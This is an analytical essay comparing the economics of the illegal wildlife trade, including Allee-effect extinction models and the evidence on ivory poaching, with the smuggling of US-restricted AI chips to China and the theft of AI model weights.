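# Does the wildlife black market predict the smuggling of restricted AI chips and the theft of model weights?

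## What is being compared, and what would count as a successful prediction?

The illegal wildlife trade is the buying and selling of animals, plants and their parts in breach of the laws that protect them. Some researchers think that as a species grows rarer, its rising price can attract more poachers, who make it rarer still. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) named this the anthropogenic Allee effect in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*. In this effect, rarity raises a species' price faster than the cost of finding it, so hunting stays profitable until the last animal is gone.

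Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and a smuggling trade has grown up around them. AI companies also guard the files that hold their trained models, which a thief could copy. Like ivory, these chips and files are in high demand, but the law or the owner restricts access to them. No published study appears to have tested directly whether the resemblance goes any further. Anything that findings about wildlife trafficking suggest about AI chips therefore remains an inference until data on chips support it.

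### Protected wildlife

The main international law on wildlife trade is CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora. It has 184 member countries and covers about 40,000 species (Midgette and Gore, 2026, *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*). The treaty sorts them into three lists. Appendix I, the strictest, covers about 1,100 species threatened with extinction. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES Appendices* gives gorillas, sea turtles and giant pandas as examples. An Appendix I specimen may cross a border only in exceptional circumstances and with permits from both countries, and the importing country may not grant its permit for a mainly commercial purpose. Appendix II holds most of the listed species, including lions and American ginseng, and allows commercial trade under an export permit.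 Appendix III is for species that a single country protects and wants help protecting.

CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, regulates trade across borders. It leaves arrests, prosecutions and most domestic sales to national law, and its secretariat has no police. A product that is illegal to import can therefore still be legal to sell within a country. All eight species of pangolin, a scaly anteater, have been on Appendix I since 2017, which generally bans international commercial trade in them, but China still allows domestic sales of scales from verified government stockpiles.

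The wildlife supply chain that Midgette and Gore describe resembles those of many other trades. Harvesters take the animal or plant, intermediaries bundle and move the goods, and retailers sell them, often beside legal stock. The goods nearly always travel on legal routes such as commercial shipping, the post and passenger flights. The mark-up stands out. By figures that Midgette and Gore call dated, a kilogram of pangolin scales earned a Nigerian poacher $5 to $10 and sold for $450 to $650 in illegal markets in Vietnam and China. The price that tempts a poacher is therefore far lower than the price buyers pay, and a rise in one need not raise the other.

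### Restricted chips

AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Most of the chips at issue come from the US company Nvidia. To add up the computing capacity of different chips, analysts use "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and enforces export controls, began to require a licence for exports of advanced chips to China. The rule used performance thresholds, and Nvidia designed chips to fall below them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company cut the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the results to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 to cover both, and Nvidia responded with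 a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for that one too, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Wildlife traders can't redesign a species to fall just outside Appendix I, so this is an early sign that the two kinds of restriction may behave differently.

The controls in force at the end of 2026 are a licensing system in which many applications are refused, which is looser than a flat ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency judges applications for certain chips. One of its conditions limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what goes to customers in the United States. The licensing requirement also applies when a company headquartered in China takes delivery at a subsidiary in another country,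 which BIS confirmed in May 2026 according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A November 2026 rule extends the controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to such companies.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled good out of its legal supply chain to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, distinguishes it from resale, the later trade among brokers and customers inside China. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed servers on to China. Other cases are far smaller. Using trade and company records, C4ADS (2026) found Chinese universities and research institutes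 buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

US rules cover transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so a broker in Shenzhen who sells a smuggled H100 breaks US law, but according to Epoch AI the sale is not illegal under Chinese law. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet whose reporters met middlemen and repair shops in China, found people treating the trade as ordinary business. According to Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, which relies on unnamed sources, Chinese customs officers had done little to stop chips on which importers paid duty, but later extended their checks to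 high-end chips smuggled past the US controls.

### Model weights

An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations. Its designers fix the arrangement of those operations, and training then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside them until the outputs become useful. Those numbers are the model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that weights matter more than the rest of the software because producing new ones requires large clusters of advanced chips and a great deal of data, while the arrangement and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and suitable chips can run the model.

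Nearly all the cost of model weights is in producing the first copy. The finished weights are a computer file, which can be duplicated with some storage and a network connection. The agency wrote that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The owner still has the original after the theft, which isn't true of tusks or servers.

The same 2025 framework would have placed the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under export control, but BIS never enforced it. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew the framework and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, removed the export category created for weights. Weights are scarce today mainly because developers keep them secret and secure. Some developers publish their weights, so there is no need to steal them.

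### Scarcity and rarity value

Two different things can push up the price of a good in short supply, and the wildlife argument leans on the less familiar one.

Rarity value is the extra amount buyers pay because a thing is rare, apart from its use. It differs from ordinary scarcity, which is too little supply at the old price. If a village shop runs out of stamps in the week before Christmas, a neighbour with a spare book of them could sell it for more than its face value, because people have cards to post. This shortage ends when the shop gets a fresh delivery. A collector with nothing to post might still buy a misprinted stamp, mostly because only a few dozen copies survive, and would want it less if someone found ten thousand more in an attic.

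Let *v* be the value a buyer gets from using an item and *N* the number of such items in existence. The most that buyer will pay is *v* + *r*(*N*), where *r* is rarity value and shrinks as *N* grows. Under ordinary scarcity, *r* is zero. The price still rises when *N* falls, because the remaining units go to the buyers with the highest *v*, but no buyer wants the item more than before. A Veblen good is similar in that some buyers want more of it when its price is higher, because the price signals exclusivity. Midgette and Gore suspect that some wildlife products behave this way.

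For chips, the natural starting assumption is that *r* is close to zero, because a company that trains models wants calculations done, and an H100 does the same number of them however many other H100s exist. Gamers Nexus met users in China who joked about measuring wealth in chips, which is weak evidence that chips also have status value.

The distinction between ordinary scarcity and rarity value matters more for policy than for predicting extinction. The extinction model by Courchamp and colleagues, described in the next section, requires only that someone will always pay enough to cover the rising cost of finding the last animals. A buyer with an urgent practical use could pay that much, just as a collector could. Extra legal supply should end ordinary scarcity, but its effect on a market driven by rarity value is much harder to predict.

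### Three links and how each could fail

The wildlife claim is that scarcity raises prices, higher prices lead to more poaching, and more poaching increases scarcity. The process reinforces itself only if all three links hold.

A successful prediction should cover more than mark-ups and smuggling, which appear around almost every prohibition, including alcohol. Someone who knew nothing about the wildlife trade would have expected both around AI chips. If chips show only higher prices and more smuggling, the wildlife research correctly predicted the direction of change but added little to ordinary economics. Its distinctive prediction is a closed loop, in which illegal taking makes the good scarcer and so leads to more taking.

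The account of wildlife markets is also less settled than the analogy requires. Courchamp and colleagues warned that correlation does not prove causation, and that the only true test would be to track a species' demand curve as the species became rarer, which they thought unfeasible. Twenty years later, Midgette and Gore still describe the patterns that fit their own version of the loop as correlational. They also distinguish wildlife from manufactured contraband, which would include smuggled chips, because technology cannot overcome a biological limit on supply.

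**Scarcity raises the price.** For chips, the test is the premium, which is the gap between a chip's price where it is banned and its price where it is legal, as a share of the legal price. Premiums that widen when controls tighten and narrow when supply eases would support the link. Premiums that don't respond to these changes would count against it, as would premiums that only cover sellers' expected losses from seizures, fines and prison, because this risk compensation is a cost of doing business. Scarcity rent is the part of the premium that remains after all the seller's costs, and it reflects supply falling short of demand. Rarity value in the strict sense would require more unusual evidence, such as buyers paying extra for an old, hard-to-find chip when a better one is legally available for less.

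The link between restricted access and price is harder to test for model weights because they have no price list. Sales or offers to buy would support the link if the sums rose as fewer people had access. If a thief takes weights for his own use, there is no price to examine, so the theft neither supports nor refutes the link.

**The price draws more illegal taking.** For chips, this predicts that diversion rises after premiums do, with enforcement and the number of chips within smugglers' reach held constant. If diversion only tracked the volume of legal shipments to neighbouring countries, price would explain little of it. Diversion is hard to measure, as illegal wildlife trade is. US seizures of illegal wildlife rose from 12,751 in 2013 to 20,762 in 2017, and Midgette and Gore point out that the increase could reflect a bigger market or busier inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that anywhere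 from 10% to 80% of chip diversion comes to light, so a count of indictments cannot confirm or rule out this link. For weights, the link predicts more attempts to steal those that would sell for more, or save the thief more, after allowing for how well each developer guards them. An intelligence service acting on orders may not respond to price as a poacher does.

**The taking deepens the scarcity.** Poaching makes elephants scarcer because a dead elephant has no more calves and the survivors breed slowly. Pregnancy lasts 22 months, and females start to breed at about ten years old. A diverted chip still works in another building, and the factory makes more. The link would hold for chips if diversion left the same Chinese buyers facing a tighter market, perhaps because governments tightened controls each time a scheme was exposed. It would fail if smuggled chips simply relieved the shortage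 and lowered the premium. Stealing weights directly increases supply, because each theft adds a copy. The link would hold for weights only if thefts led developers to lock up their other models so tightly that access shrank overall.

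## How can rarity drive a species to extinction?

Economic models usually predict that hunting will stop before a species goes extinct. The last few animals are hard to find, and eventually a hunter spends more looking for one than it will sell for. Hunters then give up, and the survivors breed. Changing one assumption in the ordinary model produces an exception called the anthropogenic Allee effect.

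### Why hunting usually stops in time

Courchamp and colleagues began with the Gordon-Schaefer model, a standard account of how people exploit a wild population that nobody controls. It follows the number of animals, *x*, and the amount of hunting, *E*, which could be a number of expeditions per year:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *qxE*

d*E*/d*t* = α(*pqxE* − *cE*)

The top line gives the change in the number of animals. The growth rate of a small population with plenty of room is *r* (unrelated to the rarity value in the previous section). *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can support, and growth slows to zero as *x* approaches it. Hunters kill *qxE* animals a year, where *q* is the share of the population that one expedition kills.

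The bottom equation gives the change in hunting. Hunters receive a price *p* for each animal and pay *c* for each expedition, so the bracket contains their total profit. Hunting grows when this profit is positive and shrinks when it is negative, and α sets how fast hunters respond.

One expedition kills *qx* animals and costs *c*, so each animal costs *c*/(*qx*). If the population *x* halves, the cost of each animal doubles. At a fixed price *p*, hunting breaks even when *p* = *c*/(*qx*), or when the population is *c*/(*pq*). Below that population, hunters lose money and leave.

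*High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct* (Holden and McDonald-Madden, 2017) uses rough figures for African elephants from earlier research. About 300,000 elephants live in a habitat that could hold 500,000, and a small population would grow by 6% a year. A poaching expedition costs $2,000 and kills 0.0012% of the population, which is currently 3.6 elephants. Each elephant therefore costs about $556 to poach, and poaching gangs receive $3,000 for it. If the price stayed at $3,000, these figures imply that the population would eventually settle at about 55,600.

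Poaching would continue at that level, but poachers would take only as many elephants as the herd replaced, just under 3,000 a year. In the long run, poachers would supply more ivory at a lower price. At $667 per elephant, the herd would settle at 250,000, where it grows fastest, and poachers could take 7,500 a year indefinitely. Economists call this a backward-bending supply curve. Past a certain point, a higher price leads hunters to deplete the population so far that they have fewer animals to sell.

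### When the price rises faster than the cost

Courchamp and colleagues replaced the fixed price with one that rises as the animals become rarer. Suppose that below some population size, someone will always pay more for an animal than the *c*/(*qx*) it costs to catch. Price and cost are equal at some population size, but the population doesn't settle there. If it is slightly larger, hunting loses money, hunters leave and the animals multiply. If it is slightly smaller, hunting pays, the population falls, and the gap between price and cost widens.

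In what ecologists call an Allee effect, a population does badly because it is small. Its members may be unable to find mates or hunt together, for example. In severe cases, the population dies out once it falls below a threshold. Courchamp and colleagues added "anthropogenic", meaning caused by humans, to the name because buyers create the threshold in their model, even if the animals are biologically healthy.

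The 2006 paper showed this with a sketch of two crossing lines. It left open how steeply the price has to rise, and Holden and McDonald-Madden answered that with a formula for the price:

*P*(*x*) = *a* + *b*/*x*^*z*

Here *a* is the price that hunters get when the species is common, *b* is the extra amount they would get for the very last animal, and *z* measures how sharply the price responds to rarity. If *a* is zero, dividing the price by the cost of killing an animal gives

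price ÷ cost = (*bq*/*c*) × *x*^(1 − *z*)

As the animals disappear, this ratio falls towards zero if *z* is below 1, so hunting stops being profitable, but it grows without limit if *z* is above 1, which makes extinction possible. For example, halving the population doubles the cost of finding an animal, while the price rises by 41% if *z* is 0.5 and by 183% if *z* is 1.5. If *z* is exactly 1, price and cost rise by the same proportion, so hunting is profitable either at every population size or at none.

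So a price that rises with rarity isn't enough to drive a species to extinction. The price has to keep up with the cost of finding each animal. If a population falls by nine tenths, that cost rises tenfold, so a tripling of the price falls far short.

### The elephant calculation

Holden and McDonald-Madden had too little data to estimate *z* for ivory, so they tried 0.5 and 1.5. They meant to choose *b* so that poachers receive $3,000 per elephant today in both cases, so *b* should be 3,000 × 300,000^*z*, which is about 1.64 million when *z* is 0.5 and 493 billion when *z* is 1.5. The two prices then start out the same but diverge quickly as the number of elephants changes.

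| Elephants left | Cost of killing one | Fixed price | Price if *z* = 0.5 | Price if *z* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $556 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 30,000 | $5,560 | $3,000 | $9,490 | $94,900 |
| 3,000 | $55,600 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $3 million |

When *z* is 0.5, price equals cost at about 10,300 elephants, roughly 2% of what the habitat could hold. In the simulation, the population swings up and down towards that number, with intense bursts of poaching. The species survives in the model, but with less than a fifth of the elephants that a fixed price would have left. Holden and McDonald-Madden warn that extinction is likely when such swings bring a population close to zero, because a run of bad luck can then kill the remaining animals.

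With *z* at 1.5, the threshold is about 8.7 million elephants. The habitat can hold only 500,000, so any herd it can support is below the threshold. Even when the habitat is full, an elephant that costs $333 to kill would sell for about $1,390. Poaching is always profitable, and in the simulation the herd declines faster and faster until it is extinct.

The published value of *b* for *z* = 0.5 is a misprint. Both the preprint and the journal version of Holden and McDonald-Madden give 530,000, which makes today's price about $970 and lets the elephant population settle near 99,000. A value of 1.64 million reproduces the $3,000 price and the 10,300 elephants that they report. For *z* = 1.5, the text gives 470 billion and a figure caption gives 150 billion, but the elephants die out with either value.

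A bigger problem is the bottom right corner of the table, where poachers earn $3 million per elephant when 3,000 are left. The same formula puts the last elephant at $493 billion, which nobody could pay. Holden and McDonald-Madden acknowledge that true extinction in their model needs a price that becomes infinite as the population approaches zero, because the cost of finding an animal also becomes infinite. If poachers could never get more than $100,000 per elephant, poaching would become unprofitable at about 1,700 elephants. A ceiling of $3 million would leave 56. A realistic limit on price therefore leads to a very small surviving population instead of extinction, though the difference may not matter much to a conservationist.

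### Why the number of hunters matters

The sketch by Courchamp and colleagues suggests that populations above a fixed threshold recover and those below it die out. Holden and McDonald-Madden showed that this is only roughly right, because the outcome also depends on how much hunting there is at the start. Hunters who aren't making money take time to quit, and they keep killing animals until they do.

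In one of their examples, *z* is 2 and the threshold is 10 animals. Solving their equations shows that a population of 20 dies out if hunting starts at more than about 2.2 times the level the animals can withstand, even though hunting loses money at that population size and the simple argument predicts a recovery. Hunters push the number below 10 before enough of them have left, and then the rising price draws hunters back. Conversely, a population of 5 recovers if hunting starts below about a quarter of the level the animals can withstand, because they multiply past the threshold before the hunters arrive.

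How much this matters depends on how quickly hunters respond. If they join and quit almost immediately, the threshold is close to the fixed number in the original sketch. If they respond slowly, the initial amount of hunting matters more, and a sudden increase from some outside cause, such as an economic crisis, could doom a population that had looked safe.

### How a small minimum price can doom a large population

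So far we have assumed that *a*, the price of an animal when the species is common, is zero. This is convenient but unrealistic, since most animals that people hunt are worth something even when they are common.

When animals are abundant, killing one costs so little that even a tiny minimum price leaves a profit. In another of Holden and McDonald-Madden's examples, with *z* = 2, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *q* = 10, hunting without a minimum price pays only when fewer than 5 animals remain. With a minimum price of 0.004, a fifth of the price at that threshold, hunting loses money only when there are between 7 and 18 animals. Below 7 it pays because the animals are rare and valuable, and above 18 because they are easy to find.

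A large population can therefore attract so many hunters that they drive it from above 18 animals to below 7 before enough of them quit. If only hunting limits the population, the equations imply that every population that starts above about 29 animals goes extinct, however little hunting there is at first. If habitat also limits the population, some populations settle at around 18, but Holden and McDonald-Madden still found that populations near carrying capacity could die out after starting with very little hunting.

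In the 2006 account, a population above the threshold falls below it only if something outside the market, such as a natural disaster, pushes it there. This result shows that a minimum price can cause that decline through the market alone.

Pangolins may be a real example. Midgette and Gore report that people often catch them while gardening or walking between places, and that many poachers earn more from selling the meat locally than from the scales. Almost any price is enough to make a pangolin found by chance worth taking. Meat sales set a minimum price that doesn't depend on how rare pangolins are. A related explanation for extinctions doesn't involve rarity value. Hunters looking for a common species may kill a rare one whenever they come across it, and sales of the common species cover the cost of the trip.

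### Enforcement when buyers prize rarity

In these equations, patrols and prison sentences raise *c*, the cost of an expedition. In the elephant example with *z* at 1.5, doubling that cost to $4,000 would slow the decline, but the elephants would still die out. Poaching a herd of 300,000 would remain profitable until the cost rose above $10,800. The price goes up as the herd shrinks, so the longer governments wait, the more they have to raise the cost.

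Chen (2015) found in *Poachers and Snobs* that anti-poaching policies prevent less poaching when people value rare wildlife more highly. Stricter enforcement still reduces poaching, though perhaps not by much.

Suppose each extra horn on the market costs poachers $1 more to obtain than the one before and lowers the price buyers will pay by $1. If patrols add $100 to the cost of every horn, sales fall by 50. Now suppose buyers also care about rarity, so each extra horn lowers the price by $3. The same patrols still reduce sales, but only by 25, because every horn they keep off the market makes the remaining ones more attractive to buyers.

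For this reason, Chen doubted that policies aimed at supply are the best way to protect such species. Holden and colleagues (2019), in *Increase anti-poaching law enforcement or reduce demand*, found that the choice between enforcement and reducing demand depends only on social and economic unknowns, not ecological ones. In their examples of ivory and bushmeat, campaigns to reduce demand could be better value than enforcement if they lowered prices modestly.

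Chen has since stressed that poachers can also evade enforcement by moving. According to Wake Forest University's *On Earth Day*, poaching fell sharply in some heavily guarded regions, while Kruger National Park lost 175 rhinos in 2025, double the number in 2024. That fits displacement, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether the same poachers moved.

### What the model assumes

The argument depends on open access, meaning that nobody can keep hunters out. A poacher gains nothing by sparing a young elephant, because another gang will probably kill it soon. An owner who could exclude others would have a reason to leave enough animals to breed. Harris, Cooney and Leader-Williams (2013), in *Application of the Anthropogenic Allee Effect Model to Trophy Hunting*, objected to using aggregated statistics to argue that this model explains unsustainable trophy hunting. They wanted data from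 particular sites and thought managers should look first at corruption, insecure property rights and whether local people get a fair share of the benefits.

The model also requires a stock that replaces itself. Even in a fast-breeding species, new animals have to come from surviving parents, whereas new chips don't come from existing ones. The growth rate *r* does not appear in the formula for the threshold, but it determines how much hunting the animals can withstand. A small elephant herd growing at 6% a year could survive about 5,000 expeditions annually, and one growing at 12% could survive about 10,000. Slow breeders are therefore easier to push below the threshold and less likely to recover once below it.

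The most questionable assumption is that price depends on how many animals are alive. Buyers see only how much is for sale, which can rise as the population falls. During a surge of poaching, for example, elephants become rarer while more ivory reaches the market. Holden and McDonald-Madden chose their formula because it matched the original sketches. They accept that it is hard to know whether price depends on population or market supply, since the two may often rise and fall together.

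*Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (Burgess, Costello and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which price depends on the quantity sold. When sales fall by 1%, the price rises by *f* percent. When the population falls by 1%, the cost of catching an animal rises by β percent. If hunters take only as many animals as a small population replaces, sales shrink in proportion to the population, so price and cost can be compared directly. Extinction is possible if *f* is greater than β, or if the two are equal and the price is high enough to begin with. This generalizes the earlier condition on *z*, since the Gordon-Schaefer model sets β to 1.

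Letting β vary matters because the cost of finding animals does not always rise as steeply as Gordon and Schaefer assumed. Some fish gather in schools of about the same size however few fish are left, so a boat that finds a school still fills its nets. If the area a species occupies shrinks as fast as its numbers, β falls to zero or below, and hunters can profitably take the last animals even if rarity does not raise the price. Burgess and colleagues found that a perfect substitute, one that buyers cannot tell from the real thing, tends to prevent extinction driven by rarity value because it limits how far the price can rise.

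The two versions also have different implications for governments that sell confiscated goods. If price depends on the quantity for sale, selling a stockpile of ivory should lower the price and make poaching less profitable. If price depends on the number of living elephants, the sale would not change it.

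## How strong is the evidence from wildlife markets?

Rarity can drive a species to extinction only if its price rises faster than the cost of finding it and poachers respond by taking more. Researchers have looked for parts of this process in markets for butterflies, hunting trophies, caged birds, rhino horn and ivory. They have good evidence that rare species usually cost more, and reasonable evidence that higher ivory prices lead to more elephant poaching. None of these studies traces the whole process in a single species.

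### Rarer species usually cost more

In Papua New Guinea, villagers catch butterflies and sell them to insect collectors. Courchamp and colleagues divided each species' price by the male's wingspan, since larger butterflies might cost more anyway, and compared the result with how common the species was. The correlation, calculated from every possible pair of species, was −0.39 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, this means that the rarer species cost more for its size in about 70% of pairs.

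They found a similar pattern, with a tau of −0.34, among 57 species and subspecies of wild sheep, goats and their relatives. They used the prices that hunting tour operators advertised online for the 2006 season, adjusted for trophy size. They scored each animal's rarity by its protection under CITES and local law and its place on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) register of extinction risk. Including legal protection in the score makes the result harder to interpret, because governments issue few hunting permits for protected animals, so a permit would be expensive even if hunters cared nothing about rarity.

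The comparison of exotic pets has the same weakness. The price list of France's largest reptile dealer shows higher prices by weight for species covered by CITES than for other species, among amphibians, lizards, snakes and turtles alike. But trading a CITES species involves permits and paperwork, which add to the seller's costs.

Tau also uses only the order of prices, so it can't show how steeply price rises with rarity, or whether it rises faster than the cost of finding the animal. A villager who spends three days looking for a rare butterfly will want more for it than for one he caught in an hour. If a few collectors want that butterfly for its looks, its price could be high even if nobody values its rarity.

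Johnson, Kansky and colleagues (2010) separated rarity from size more carefully in *Size, Rarity and Charisma*. They collected 147 pamphlets covering ten African countries from safari operators at a hunting convention in Nevada. Among antelopes, buffalo and their relatives, the average price of a hunt rose from $610 for species in the safest Red List category to $3,112 for "vulnerable" ones. Larger animals cost more, but threat category explained roughly another 10% of the variation in price after allowing for country and size. The researchers found no link between rarity and price for jackals, foxes, baboons and monkeys. Rarity seems to raise the price of animals that hunters already want, but to have little effect on the price of those they regard as pests.

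African trophy hunting is also licensed, so a landowner can respond to stronger demand by raising prices instead of letting hunters kill more animals. One operator in western Zimbabwe charged $4,000 for a lion just before a hunting ban in 2005 and $30,000 in 2009. A shortage of permits could have caused that increase whether or not lions had become rarer.

Following one species over time avoids some of these problems. Indonesians prize the straw-headed bulbul for its song. According to BirdGuides' *Illegal trade is driving Straw-headed Bulbul towards extinction*, surveyors found only 71 of the birds in 11 markets in 2014 and 2015, and prices had risen to more than 20 times their 1987 level as the number in markets fell. Differences between species can't explain the price increase, but rising incomes or an ordinary shortage could explain some of it.

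A species can also be at risk without such a price rise. Indonesian bird keepers use crested jayshrikes to teach songs to birds that enter singing competitions. Nijman (2026), in *Risk of Secondary Extinction in the Asian Songbird Trade*, found that the price of one kind of jayshrike went from $103 to $110 over the study, while the price of another fell from $57 to $41. Trappers illegally catch thousands of jayshrikes a year, and the demand for complex songs could drive them to extinction even if nobody pays extra for a rare one.

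### Do people want rarity itself?

We can't tell from prices whether buyers like rarity or simply have to pay more for animals that are hard to get. An experiment can test this by changing only whether an animal is labeled as rare.

For *Rare Species Are Valued Big Time*, Angulo and Courchamp (2009) built a web page with buttons for two photo slideshows, one of rare animals and one of common animals. Neither slideshow ever loaded. The page recorded which button each of 2,560 visitors clicked and how long they waited. About 58% of visitors chose the rare animals first. The share was 60% among the 1,240 who tried only once and 67% among the 347 who kept trying the same slideshow, but those who tried both were almost equally likely to start with either.

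The published significance tests understate this result. They match a calculation that treats the percentages as counts, as if each group had only 100 people. The real counts give much stronger evidence that the label mattered. The waiting times were less consistent. People who tried once waited longer for the common animals, while those who kept returning to one slideshow waited longer for the rare ones.

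Clicking a button takes little effort, so the experiments at a Paris zoo are more informative. Angulo, Deves and colleagues (2009), in *Fatal attraction*, tested how much effort visitors would make to see an animal when a sign described it as rare. In one test, they put two very similar kinds of frog in separate tanks and regularly swapped the signs. Visitors generally looked longer at the frogs labelled rare. Visitors also spent longer searching a tank that contained no animals if it was labelled as holding a rare one.

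Other tests involved some effort or expense. More visitors tried to climb the stairs to see a chipmunk when it was labelled rare. A water sprinkler on the path reduced the share of people who went to see a common species by 46%, and a rare one by 36%. When the zoo asked for an extra €8, 3% of visitors agreed to pay for the rare species and none for the common one. Visitors also stole 1,185 seeds in 25 days from two jars that differed only in their labels, taking more from the one marked "rare".

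These experiments are good evidence that rarity attracts people even when everything else about an animal is the same. The payment test is the weakest, because each combination of label and fee ran for a single day, and the visitors or the weather may have differed between days. None of the tests could measure how much more a buyer would pay if a population fell from 1,000 to 100, which is the quantity the extinction model requires.

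Surveys of people who buy wildlife give less clear results. In *Wildlife trade and consumer preference for species rarity* (2019), Krishna, Darras and colleagues interviewed 504 bird-keeping households in Jambi, a city on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. Each household chose eight times between two birds at different prices, with the option of taking neither. On average, rarity in the wild did not significantly affect their choices. Households did prefer rare species among birds that local traders seldom sold, so buyers may judge rarity by what they see in shops.

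Higher prices made the Jambi households more likely to choose a bird, although the effect weakened as prices rose. This pattern would appear if the birds were Veblen goods, but also if buyers took a high price as a sign of a healthy bird or a good singer.

In a survey reported in *The Allure of the Illegal*, rarity did not increase the average amount people would pay for rhino horn, even though horn is a more valuable product and its buyers might be expected to care more about exclusivity. Hanley, Sheremet and colleagues surveyed 857 people in Vietnam who had bought rhino horn or might buy it. They offered each person hypothetical products that varied in price, in the rarity of the rhino, in whether it was wild or farmed, and in whether it survived the removal of its horn. On average, people slightly preferred horn from a species with more than 10,000 animals left to horn from one with fewer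 than 100. The estimates imply that they would pay $19,890 for 100 grams of wild horn from a dead rhino if the species was common and $19,830 if it was very rare.

By contrast, the 154 people who had bought rhino horn before leaned toward the rarer species. They would pay an estimated $11,610 for horn from the common species and $13,220 for horn from the very rare one. These dollar amounts are unreliable, because both have 95% confidence intervals more than $15,000 wide and both exceed $9,600, the highest price shown in the survey. But in the statistical model, past buyers liked common species significantly less than other people did. A poaching trade can survive on a few customers, so past buyers' preferences matter more than the average.

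People in the survey would also pay less if the trade were legal, typically 60% to 70% as much. Part of rhino horn's appeal may come from its being illegal, regardless of how many rhinos are left.

### Higher ivory prices probably do increase poaching

Comparing ivory prices with poaching is difficult because each affects the other. Strong demand raises both. A surge of poaching puts more ivory on the market, which lowers the price, and stricter enforcement can raise the price while reducing poaching. Simply plotting one against the other will show a mixture of these effects.

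Do, Levchenko and colleagues (2018), in *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching*, used the price of gold to separate the effect of ivory prices on poaching from the effect of poaching on ivory prices. Ivory keeps for decades, so traders can hold it as an investment, like gold. They will store either one only if they expect its price to rise enough to match what their money could earn elsewhere, so the two prices tend to move together. But elephant poachers have no influence over the much larger gold market. If poaching rises when the price of ivory rises with that of gold, poachers are probably responding to the price.

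The team gathered 4,873 ivory prices from 72 countries between 1970 and 2014. To measure poaching, they used records of elephant carcasses that rangers and others had found at monitoring sites in 30 African countries since 2002, and in effect calculated the share of those elephants that poachers had killed. They estimated that the price elasticity of poaching, the percentage change in poaching when the price changes by one percent, was about 0.4, so a 10% rise in the price of ivory leads to about 4% more poaching.

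This estimate is well above the 0.13 to 0.18 they got by directly comparing price and poaching at the same sites. They think errors in the price data and increasing enforcement had hidden part of the response. To illustrate their estimate, they applied it to other researchers' finding that the price of raw ivory in China fell by 65% between early 2014 and early 2017. Their elasticity implies that this fall should have reduced illegally killed elephants from 63% of carcasses to 41%.

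The estimate depends on whether the researchers include a time trend. Gold prices rose for much of the period, as did many other things that might affect poaching. When the researchers added a steady time trend, the effect of local African prices disappeared, and the elasticity for Chinese prices fell to 0.22 but remained statistically significant. They argued that leaving out the trend does not by itself bias the result. In the journal version, Do and colleagues (2021) kept the figure of 0.4 and reported that several other methods also found an elasticity below 1.

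The 0.4 estimate may also understate how strongly poachers respond, because it measures the share of carcasses that were poached, which changes less than the number of elephants killed. Suppose poachers kill 50 elephants and another 50 die naturally. If poaching rises by 10%, to 55, the poached share rises only from 50% to 52.4%, an increase of about 5%. An elasticity of 0.4 for the share would then mean roughly 0.8 for the number killed, as long as natural deaths stayed the same. At the 63% share recorded in 2014, the elasticity for the number killed would be slightly above 1.

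Hauenstein, Kshatriya and colleagues (2019), in *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They studied 53 sites from 2002 to 2017 and used the price of mammoth ivory in China to represent demand. Poaching was higher in years when the price was higher. The link was strongest within the same year, weaker with a one-year delay and absent after two years, which suggests that price changes reach poachers quickly. A model based on data up to 2013 also predicted fairly well which sites would have more poaching from 2014 to 2017.

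This is still a correlation. Every site has the same mammoth ivory price in a given year, so the study has only 16 years of price variation however many sites it includes. Both studies relied on the same monitoring programme, so any flaw in its carcass records would affect both results. Differences between places depended heavily on local conditions, with poaching worse where more people were poor, corruption was higher and law enforcement was weaker.

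Midgette and Gore were more sceptical in their 2026 review. They saw no strong evidence that ivory prices moved with poaching, which they described as stable at a low level. They warned that price data are sparse and noisy, and that changes may reflect a small number of sales. In the figures they collected, Kenyan poachers received about $15 per kilogram in 1999, nearly $190 in 2014 and $52 in 2018, with no continuous series in between.

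Midgette and Gore's judgement is hard to reconcile with other parts of their review, which reported that ivory prices and seizures rose sharply between 2008 and 2014 while elephant numbers fell. Hauenstein and colleagues estimated that poachers killed 10.4% of elephants at the monitored sites in 2011 but only 3.7% in 2017, so poaching was not stable over that decade. Poaching and ivory prices did not peak at exactly the same time, but both were much lower by 2017. Midgette and Gore did not run a statistical test of the relationship between price and poaching, and they cited neither of the two studies that did. Their warning about poor data is fair, but on balance, the evidence suggests that poaching responds to price to some extent.

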